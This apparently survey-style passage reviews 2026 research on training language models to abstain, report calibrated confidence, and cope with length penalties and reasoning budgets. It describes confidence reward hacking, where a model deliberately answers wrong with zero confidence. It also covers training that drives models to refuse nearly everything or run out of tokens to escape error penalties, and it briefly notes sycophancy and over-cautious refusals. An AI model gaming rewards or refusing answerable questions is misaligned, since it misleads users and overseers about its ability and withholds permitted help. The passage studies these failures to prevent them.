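He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show what happens when a group contains only two reward values. Call them H and L, with H the higher, and let ρ be the share of responses that earn H. Then

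R̄ = ρH + (1 − ρ)L and σ = (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

The higher reward is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the average, and the lower one is ρ(H − L) below it. Dividing by σ cancels H − L, which leaves

A(H) = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and A(L) = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The advantages depend only on how many responses earned each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. For example, if six of a model's eight responses to a question are abstentions and two are wrong, widening the gap between the two rewards doesn't change the advantages.

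| | Error penalty 1 | Error penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of an abstention | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If all eight responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The size of the penalty affects what the model learns only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

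*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once a model abstains most of the time, training encourages any answer with more than a 50 percent chance of being right. A group of G responses then typically contains at most one answer, and that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82 percent, so training promotes answers between 50 and 82 percent that the penalty should discourage. TruthRL avoids this distortion because its penalty of 1 already implies a threshold of 50 percent.

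### Following a requested accuracy

He and colleagues wanted one model that could follow different accuracy targets. The user states a target p in the prompt, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p. By Chow's rule, this requires a penalty for wrong answers of p/(1 − p), or 9 at a target of 0.9. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used GRPO to train a model with such penalties, but the model behaved almost identically at every target.

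Their own method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), makes three changes:

- It subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has a larger effect.
- It multiplies all the rewards for a target p by (1 − p)^b. At a target of 0.9 and b = 1, a right answer earns 0.1 points and a wrong one loses 0.9, instead of 1 and 9. The threshold is the same, but questions with high targets no longer dominate training.
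- It raises b gradually from 0 to 1, because large penalties teach the model to tell targets apart early on but make later training unstable.

Restoring the division by σ or keeping b at 1 throughout made the model ignore the targets again. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to tell the targets apart, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

When Qwen3 4B was trained with the full RLEC method, raising the requested accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19 to 49 percent across eight sets of questions, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68 to 81 percent. Models trained with TruthRL or Explicit Risk Thresholding barely changed their behavior in response to the target. RLEC also reduced the model's ability only slightly. When it had to answer everything, it got 57.4 percent right, compared with 58.2 percent after training for accuracy alone.

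However, 81 percent is still too low for a target of 0.9, and the results were much worse on short factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, and the model scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. A 30-billion-parameter version did no better there. He and colleagues suggest that control works better on mathematics, where the model can solve some of the problems, than on questions where it lacks the fact.

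### How training can lead a model to refuse everything

Che and colleagues found a more serious problem, which can arise even when training takes the full penalty into account. Think of the choice to answer as a gate that opens with probability P, controlled by a score v inside the model. Training adjusts v, and two forces act on it:

- **The reward** pushes v up or down in proportion to P(1 − P) × m, where m is the expected score for answering.
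- **The KL penalty** pulls v back toward its original value v₀, in proportion to P(1 − P) × β(v − v₀), where β is the strength of the penalty.

The effects of the reward and the KL penalty are both scaled by P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model close to its original behavior. But as the model answers less often, the penalty's effect weakens along with the reward's, so almost nothing pulls the model back.

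In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on half the questions and a 20 percent chance on the rest. With an error penalty of 4.5, the model gains an average of 0.45 points by answering an easy question and loses 3.4 by answering a hard one, so it should answer only the easy ones. But if the same adjustment lowers v for both kinds, the large losses on hard questions make the model abstain on easy ones too. The average reward still rises from about −1.5 toward 0, so the training curve appears to show progress even though the model is answering far fewer questions.

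According to the theory, this requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The questions share a limited control over the gate, so the model cannot adjust each one separately.
- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with short factual questions, mixed so that answering all of them would lose points. They restricted the first token to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 percent of them right. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from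 the hard questions made the model refuse the easy ones.

The model can recover from this collapse, but only after a long time. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell to about 1 in 10,000 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 training steps before it recovered. Few developers would keep training that long if the model appeared to refuse everything.

### Training a confidence report instead

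The solution that Che and colleagues propose is to have the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence c. The system abstains only in actual use, when c is below the threshold. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the bonus for being right. The squared term comes from the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate a probability is. If the model has a chance q of being right, the expected reward changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c). This is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance. The model always reports a number, so there is no gate whose closing could weaken the signal.

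Without the bonus, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong than by trying to be right. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of being right. With α = 0, an attempt with an honest confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 points on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 1. With α = 1, the honest attempt earns 1.09 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call such deliberate errors confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and they found that it occurs on practical datasets when the reward permits it.

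RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), an earlier method from Damani and colleagues, uses α = 1 and subtracts a constant 1 from every reward. Tan and colleagues prove that this method rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. Che and colleagues recommend a slightly higher bonus, because at α = 1 a model has no incentive to improve when its chance of being right and its stated confidence are both 0.

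The RLCR reward can also be derived from Chow's rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model with confidence c answers at every threshold below c, a right answer earns c − c²/2 on average over all thresholds, and a wrong one loses c²/2. Doubling these values gives the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, rather than for a single threshold as TruthRL does.

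In the tests by Che and colleagues, this training instead raised coverage. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47 to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. The confidence came from a small trained readout of the model's internal state, not from a number the model wrote. This suits short replies because it adds no visible tokens, but it requires access to the model. Che and colleagues did not test written confidence. In Kumaran's experiments, written confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by an answer than of whether the answer was right.

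RLCR has the model state its confidence as a number. To compare it with RLEC, He et al. withheld every RLCR answer whose stated confidence was below the accuracy target. With Qwen3 4B, RLCR had a higher average score across the eight sets of questions (0.173 versus 0.153) but missed the accuracy targets by more. With the 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC did better on both measures. Models trained with RLCR also stated their confidence only in steps of 0.1, so an operator could not make finer adjustments to the threshold.

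### Why did RLEC not collapse?

RLEC trains a model to choose between answering and abstaining. This is dangerous according to the collapse theory, yet the model kept answering. Dropping the division by σ can't explain why, because Che and colleagues also trained their language models without it and saw a collapse.

A likelier reason is that RLEC's training rewards answering more often. One in ten training questions had a target of 0, which carries no penalty for a wrong answer, and the other targets were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The penalty therefore averages about 1.4 at the start of training, and answering everything loses points only if the model is right less than 58 percent of the time. By the end, when b has reached 1, that figure has fallen to about 41 percent. The first condition for collapse therefore becomes harder to meet as training goes on. The prompt also includes the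 target, so the model may learn to close the gate only when the target is high.

This explanation is an inference, since Che and colleagues published before RLEC appeared. They also tested only models forced to decide on the first token, not models that can word a refusal freely. Training RLEC only on hard questions with high targets would be a good test. If the theory applies, the model should begin to refuse easy questions too.

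Che and colleagues suggest that answering every one of TruthRL's training questions may not have lost points. This is plausible with retrieved documents, where the Llama model trained only for right answers scored above 0 on three of the four test sets. Without documents, that model scored below 0 on all four, yet TruthRL answered about half of the questions. The test sets may differ from the training data, but TruthRL may also have avoided at least one of the other conditions.

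### Better abstention or better answers?

Training a model to abstain can also improve its answers, so a lower error rate doesn't prove that it has learned when to abstain. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing each trained model with the original model, which abstained when its confidence fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that both models answered the same share of questions.

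Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before it is trained to abstain. After training, it answers 70 and abstains on 30, including 24 that it previously got wrong. On the 70 it answers, training corrects three more errors than it introduces. Abstaining therefore removes 24 errors and better answering removes a net three, which leaves 40 − 24 − 3 = 13 errors in 70 answers, or a selective risk of 19 percent.

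Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model got 84.3 percent of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. The figure was 59.5 percent for a threshold on token probabilities and 84.6 percent for a threshold on semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning among samples). TruthRL's remaining advantage over a threshold on a good confidence score came entirely from better answers.

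They then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards, a combination they call TAPS. Each row of the table compares the systems' average selective risk at the coverage of the method in the first column. UCPO is a 2026 reinforcement learning method that adjusts its rewards to keep the model from abstaining too often. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

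| Abstention training | Its risk | Original model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. TruthRL did much better than that threshold, but only about as well as TAPS. Across three versions of TruthRL, TAPS with a probe had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. This advantage came from the reasoning model Qwen3 8B, where the gap was 5.1 points. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. These results support the claim that the two approaches perform about equally well, but not that thresholds are always better.

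However, a threshold is much easier to adjust. With TAPS, the operator can choose any coverage without retraining the model. The three versions of TruthRL gave abstention a reward of −0.5, 0 or 0.5, but in eight of nine cases their coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points. Normalization probably explains much of this, because all three rewards give the same advantages in a group with only abstentions and wrong answers, or only abstentions and right answers.

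In TAPS, training for accuracy often weakened the model's confidence signals, especially for Llama, though refitting the probe after training largely avoided this.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reached a similar result with Qwen3 14B. They trained the model to abstain using four variants of reinforcement learning. Separately, they trained a copy as a selector, which judged whether to show the original model's answers. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, the selector showed answers to 30.9 percent of questions, with a selective risk of 14.5 percent. The best reinforcement learning variant answered 27.6 percent, with a selective risk of 22.1 percent.

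The comparison does not settle which approach is better, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from only 504. The reinforcement learning runs also varied too much to show which variant worked best. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, every method scored lower than always abstaining would have, including the selector, which had been calibrated only on TriviaQA questions.

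### Evidence on short answers

Researchers tested all the main methods here except HALT on short factual questions, but none of the main comparisons varied a length limit. HALT's comparison with randomly shortened examples comes closest, but it concerns replies with several facts or steps. In the TAPS tests, the models reasoned in writing before giving a short answer, so those results may not hold when a model must answer immediately.

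Terven and colleagues set the tightest limit, at most 32 tokens per response during reinforcement learning. They asked for a brief answer or "IDK", so abstaining took very little space. They kept the cap constant and counted truncated answers as errors, so their results can't show how a tighter limit would affect abstention.

Researchers could test that effect by training the same model with several length limits. Without such a test, there is no direct evidence that a model trained to say "I don't know" will abstain on the same questions when a user asks for fewer words.

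## What does rewarding short answers do to calibration?

Developers often add a length penalty during training, either to save computation or to offset a reward that favors long replies without good reason. The abstention rewards in the previous section did not account for length. When a reward deducts points for every token, adding a hedge lowers the score. In one experiment, such a penalty left a model more confident and less accurate.

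### A penalty that made a model overconfident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on general user requests. A reward model, trained separately to predict which replies people prefer, scored each reply, and the researchers deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained the model four times at each penalty strength, with different random seeds.

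The evaluation measured reply length on 50 new requests and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model also answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions and gave its estimated probability that each answer was right. Calibration error is the average gap between those probabilities and actual accuracy.

| | Original model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
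| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The runs without a penalty serve as a control. They used the same reward model, requests and number of training steps, and their TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original model's. The length penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore caused the changes. At 8 points, every change except the one in MMLU accuracy was statistically significant. At 4 points, the signs of overconfidence were of borderline significance.

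Calibration worsened mainly because the model gave more wrong answers. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for 0.04. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that answers every question would drop from 12 points per 100 questions to −18. Withholding the least confident answers would also help less, because stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

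### Why would confidence rise?

Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution. A reward model can wrongly favor several features at once, and penalizing one of them pushes training toward the others. They cite evidence that reward models score the same reply higher when it ends with a higher confidence number, and can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Dropping a hedge would then shorten the reply and raise its score from the reward model.

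This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the researchers measured a stated probability and did not count hedging words. The explanation also does not account for the fall in accuracy, since dropping a hedge leaves the answer unchanged. A separate audit found that the same reward model favors invented supporting details, which is another possible cause.

The researchers did not count abstentions either. They argue that an increase in abstentions is unlikely, partly because they graded replies against reference answers. But this grading would normally mark "I don't know" as wrong, so more abstentions could explain part of the fall in TriviaQA accuracy. The rise in stated confidence makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

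The experiment covers one small model from 2024, one reward model and one set of training requests. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The result is good evidence that a length penalty can harm calibration, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in larger models.

A length penalty could also favor agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 replies by eight models to people Reddit users judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned its answer when a user objected.

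### What a hedge costs

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and deducts 0.02 points per token. "15 June, but I am not sure of the day" has nine more tokens than "15 June", counting the comma. The hedge therefore lowers the total reward by 0.18 points, and training will tend to remove it whether or not the doubt is justified.

Lowering the penalty per token may not help much with GRPO, because group normalization can magnify small differences in reward. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and half of them include this hedge, the unhedged answers get an advantage of 1 and the hedged ones −1, however small the penalty.

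The penalty also changes when it pays to answer. If an answer has m more tokens than a refusal, its expected score is higher only when its chance of being right is above

(1 + 0.02m)/2.

The table compares four replies with "I don't know.", which has four tokens including the full stop.

| Reply | Tokens | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| "15 June." | 3 | 49% |
| "15 June, but I am not sure of the day." | 12 | 58% |
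| An answer with a brief explanation | 40 | 86% |
| A longer explanation | 60 | Never worth giving |

Without the length penalty, the threshold would be 50 percent in every row, and raising it to 86 percent would take an error penalty of about 6. A developer who chose an error penalty of 1 would therefore get a far more cautious model than intended. The length penalty can remove hedges from the answers a model gives and also make it withhold long answers that are probably right. For a bare date, the second effect almost disappears because the answer and the refusal incur about the same length penalty.

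### Do length penalties cause refusals?

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, report over-cautious refusals from a model trained with a length penalty. Their evidence doesn't establish that this is the effect in the example, although it looks similar. They tracked how often GPT-4 preferred a model's replies to the same model's replies from before reinforcement learning. With a length penalty, training was more stable, but GPT-4 still preferred the newer replies less often late in training. They attribute this decline to habits that a length penalty does not address, such as excessive caution.

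One example concerns why serial killers in the 1970s and 1980s escaped capture for so long. The models trained with and without a length penalty both refused to discuss the subject, but the one trained without it refused at much greater length. In this case, the penalty seems to have shortened a refusal that training would have produced anyway.

These were also safety refusals, not admissions of ignorance, and Miao and colleagues gave examples of them without comparing how often each model refused. It is still unclear whether a length penalty makes models say "I don't know" more often.

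### Rewarding calibration as well as brevity

A developer can make hedging worthwhile by adding a reward for calibration. For example, the reward could deduct the squared gap between correctness (1 or 0) and stated confidence, as RLCR does, and treat an answer without a hedge as 100 percent confident.

If an answer has probability q of being right, the unhedged version loses 1 − q points on average through this term, while a version that states q loses q(1 − q). Hedging therefore reduces the average loss by (1 − q)² points, and is worthwhile when that exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens. With a penalty of 0.02 points per token, and ignoring the option to abstain, this gives the following limits.

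| Way of marking doubt | Extra tokens | Cost | Worth adding if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase in the example | 9 | 0.18 | 58% |
| A percentage, as in "15 June, 70%" | 3 | 0.06 | 76% |
| A one-token code | 1 | 0.02 | 86% |

With both rewards, training would favor short hedges, and long ones only for very doubtful answers. The phrase may do worse than the table suggests, since it does not state an exact probability. The developer could also exclude the confidence number from the token count, or read confidence from the model's internal state, and marking doubt would then carry no length penalty. These figures are calculations, and an actual training run might not reach the behavior that scores best.

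### Exempting some hedge words

Another option is to let a model use a few hedge words without penalty. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes such a quota for training a model to write long image captions, though the quota is meant to limit hedging. A program counts expressions such as "possibly", "appears" and "around", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one above the quota. A typical caption of 150 to 300 words is allowed one to three hedges, but a ten-word reply would be allowed none.

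The penalty cut hedging by about half, from 1.75 to 0.89 expressions per 100 words, with little change in measured errors. False claims went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and omissions from 0.76 to 0.80. This may not carry over to factual questions, because the model was given the image and the grader could check whether a doubt was justified.

Short replies would need a fixed allowance, such as nine hedge tokens that don't count toward length. In the earlier example, the hedge would then no longer lower the reward, but it wouldn't raise it either. Nothing in the reward would encourage the model to hedge doubtful answers more often than safe ones, and training with a reward model that favors confidence could still remove the hedges. An exemption therefore works best together with a reward for calibration. Its effect also depends on which words count as hedges. The list in *ClaimDiff-RL* includes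 "about" and "approximately", so a similar list would treat "about 1958" as a hedge even when it is the most accurate answer the model can give.

### Penalizing only what exceeds a cap

If the penalty applies only above a cap, a hedge incurs no penalty as long as the reply stays within the cap. With a cap of 40 tokens, the thresholds for the first three replies in the table would all return to 50 percent.

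In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a strict version of this on models that reason at length before answering. Any response over 4,000 tokens, including the reasoning, earned zero reward. At the start of training, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half of the problems, mainly because they were too long, so the model learned nothing from these problems. Later, the model got all 16 attempts right on nearly 40 percent of the problems. These easy problems pushed it toward responses of about 2,000 tokens, half the cap.

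The researchers made three changes to the training:

- They discarded problems on which all attempts earned the same reward and drew new ones.
- They normalized rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group.
- They relaxed a limit on how far one training step can raise a token's probability. The old limit had often blocked learning on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models use when they reconsider.

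With these changes, the average response of a 7-billion-parameter model shrank by 69 percent, from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly on all five sets of math problems. Liu and colleagues also tried more complex length penalties with the same training method. These produced different trade-offs between accuracy and length but did not improve on the best combinations of the two.

Training abstention with this design would require two adjustments. If wrong answers earn −1 and abstentions earn 0, an overlong response must not also earn 0, because a model could then avoid the error penalty by exceeding the length cap. The design also discards problems with uniform rewards, which removes the questions that the model always gets wrong, where it most needs to learn to abstain. The developer could add some abstentions to the responses for those questions so that the rewards differ.

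### Reinforcing the shortest right answer

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, found that shorter attempts at a problem were at first more likely to be right, but that this advantage faded as a length penalty kept shortening the responses. Stronger penalties also reduced accuracy faster. Their method gives extra weight to the shortest right answer in each group instead of using an explicit length penalty. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems.

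| Training | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 68.9% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 5,998 | 70.6% |
| Penalty based on a fixed length limit | 4,311 | 67.6% |
| Penalty relative to other attempts | 3,967 | 64.4% |
| Extra weight on the shortest right answer | 5,133 | 71.7% |
| Extra weight and fixed-limit penalty | 3,838 | 68.4% |

This method should give models less reason to abstain, because an abstention is not a right answer and gets no bonus for being short. But it can still discourage hedging, because when "15 June" and "Possibly 15 June" are both right, the shorter answer gets the extra weight.

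### Which remedies have researchers tested for abstention?

None of these experiments shows whether a remedy preserves well-judged abstention. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues focus on accuracy and length, mostly for mathematics problems that have an answer. The caption study measured hedges, false claims and omissions. Combining a length penalty with a calibration reward looks like the most promising remedy for short factual answers, but the support for it here comes from the calculation above.

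Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in rewards. They list only one that tracked refusals and none that measured confidence in the trained model's replies. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of replies cannot show whether a bias is gone or has moved to another feature.

In one test, a published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all replies, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 among replies to the same prompt, which are the replies GRPO compares. A developer who adds a length penalty therefore needs to test replies written by the trained model, and to check confidence and abstention as well as length.

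## What changes when the limit also covers reasoning?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, as OpenAI's developer guide describes for its current models. A total token cap covers both the working and the answer. If the working uses up the cap, the user pays for the tokens but gets no response, not even "I don't know".

Under a cap, the system can submit a right answer, a wrong answer, or nothing. Coverage counts only the questions that get an answer, right or wrong. When the system submits nothing, it may have abstained, or the cap may have cut it off before it answered.

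*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that six recent models still lost substantial accuracy as simulated caps tightened from about 32,000 tokens to about 1,000. Without a tight cap, the models' average use ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens. Models with shorter reasoning tended to lose less accuracy.

### Forcing an answer before the tokens run out

Budget forcing reserves part of the cap for the answer. Software stops the reasoning at a set point, inserts the marker that normally ends it, and lets the model write an answer with the remaining tokens. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, divided a cap of 4,096 tokens into 2,046 for reasoning, 2,046 for the answer and four for markers.

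On 500 mathematics problems from the DAPO set, the model Qwen3-8B got 7.6 percent right and 0.4 percent wrong without forcing, and submitted nothing for the other 92 percent. Forcing it to answer raised right answers to 28.6 percent and wrong ones to 10.6 percent. About two thirds of the additional answers were right, so forcing was worthwhile if the error penalty was below about 2.1. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, forcing raised right answers from 10.0 to 22.7 percent and wrong ones from 1.7 to 18.7 percent, so it was worthwhile only if the penalty was below about 0.75.

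When a model has to answer before it finishes reasoning, it is often wrong because it has not settled on an answer yet. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, asked models for an answer at many points in their reasoning. On one problem, a model answered 37 ten times in a row, but reached the correct answer, 46, when allowed to finish reasoning. Across two models and three sets of mathematics problems, rewording the request changed the answer 54 percent of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16 percent near the end. An early answer may be a placeholder that the model produces only because the software requires one.

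Agreement between answers is a less useful confidence signal within a single attempt, because each answer draws on the same unfinished reasoning, whereas separate attempts can expose an error in one of them. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules that stop the reasoning when successive answers agree, and none met any of the three standards they had set for accuracy and token savings. DEER, a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in its reasoning, met all three. When both methods saved 28 percent of tokens, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and the best agreement rule lowered it by 6.0.

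### Does more reasoning help a model know when to abstain?

More reasoning can make a model more confident in its correct answers. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on the 30 problems of AIME24, a mathematics contest. The researchers fixed the reasoning length at values between 500 and 8,000 tokens. If a model started to end its reasoning early, software added the word "Wait", and when the model reached the limit, the software forced an answer. The system then withheld any answer whose probability was below a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

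As DeepSeek-R1-32B reasoned for longer, it found more right answers and its average confidence in them rose. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, it rarely answered at small reasoning budgets and answered more often at large ones. The accuracy of the answers it gave sometimes fell as the budget grew, mainly because it was answering more problems.

With an error penalty of 1, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores. The two models had performed about equally when wrong answers weren't penalized, but with the penalty and the threshold, DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better than the other model at larger budgets.

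AIME problems all have answers, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that don't, such as how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg when the dog's weight is missing. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percent. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science.

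Raising the reasoning budget of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions. But its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems with missing information, and worsened on another. Sometimes the model made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. Someone who sees only the short answer misses that doubt. Software could search the reasoning for it, but when Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their scoring, they also flagged more questions that the models should have answered. The problem was worst for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work.

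The two studies are compatible. More reasoning raises confidence in right answers when the model can find them, but it also gives the model more opportunity to justify a made-up answer when the question has none.

### Have newer models fixed this?

Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was, but the models still abstained less reliably than people did. The gap between the models' accuracy on answerable questions and their abstention on unanswerable ones was also larger than in the ordinary versions of the same models.

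The models typically detected the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same pattern. Reinforcement learning made a model better at both detecting missing information and abstaining, but the model still often answered after detecting a gap. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on robot instructions paired with images, GPT-5.4 models abstained less often at higher reasoning levels.

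None of these studies tested GPT-6 models, which may behave differently. GPT-6 Astra readily used the "I don't know" option in *FinCutBench*, but it also withheld many correct answers.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to stop sooner. Their reward is

0.5 + 0.5Y − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where Y is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that notes missing information. Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. It earns about 0.63 points if it reasons for 40 sentences and 0.92 if it stops after 12.

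The researchers compared this reward with one that rewards accuracy and subtracts a plain length penalty. Both made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, but the plain penalty lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points, compared with 3 for the new reward. On unanswerable questions, the plain penalty also cut reasoning from 1,261 tokens to 243, while the new reward cut it to 591, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Penalizing only the reasoning after the model finds a gap therefore looks safer than penalizing all of it, though the evidence comes from small models.

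### Two thresholds for stopping

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and monitor its confidence as it reasons. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. If confidence reaches the upper threshold, the system stops and gives the answer. If it falls to the lower one, the system stops and abstains because the model is unlikely to solve the problem. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also addresses abstention on well-posed questions that the model may be unable to answer.

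The lower threshold rises during the reasoning, so the model must keep becoming more confident to continue. After w tokens, it equals

l + (u − l)/(1 + e^(−c(w − sB))),

where B is the token cap, l and u are the lowest and highest possible thresholds, c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets when. For example, let B be 8,000, l be 0, u be 0.9, c be 0.001 and s be 0.5. The model then needs a confidence of 11 percent after 2,000 tokens, 45 percent after 4,000 and 79 percent after 6,000. A model stuck at 30 percent would stop after about 3,300 tokens.

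Each threshold has its own kind of error:

- **Stopping with a wrong answer.** The upper threshold incurs an error of 1 when the system stops there and the answer is wrong.
- **Giving up too soon.** The error at the lower threshold is the share of steps, from the stopping point to the cap, at which the model would have had the right answer. If the system stops at step 6 of 10 and the answer would have been right at steps 8, 9 and 10, the error is 3/5.

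The developer chooses a limit for each error rate and uses labelled problems to find thresholds that keep the rates below those limits with high probability. If several thresholds qualify, the method selects the one that wastes the least reasoning. The guarantee assumes that the error rates change steadily with the thresholds, and that adding the lower threshold doesn't raise the error rate at the upper one. The limit on wrong answers applies to the error rate across all problems, so selective risk, the error rate among answered problems only, can exceed it.

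With Qwen3-8B and only 50 calibration problems, measured error rates generally stayed below the limits. Token savings depended on how many problems the model could solve within the cap. When it could solve three quarters of them, the upper threshold provided most of the savings. When it could solve half or fewer, the model often never became confident enough to reach the upper threshold and used the whole budget. Adding the lower threshold in those cases saved tokens at similar accuracy, but this threshold was less reliable when the model's reasoning was longer in the test than in calibration.

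### Why penalties reward running out of tokens

With Tail-CRC, a method from November 2026, Chen and Li instead train a model to solve as many problems as possible within the cap, then set a threshold for withholding doubtful answers. They don't penalize wrong answers during training because a model can escape the penalty by never finishing.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, running out of tokens six times and giving a wrong answer twice. If the reward is −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an unfinished attempt, the average is −0.25. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with this average, so unfinished attempts are 0.25 above it and wrong answers are 0.75 below. Training then makes the model more likely to run out of tokens, even though no attempt solved the problem. If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, all eight attempts get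 the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

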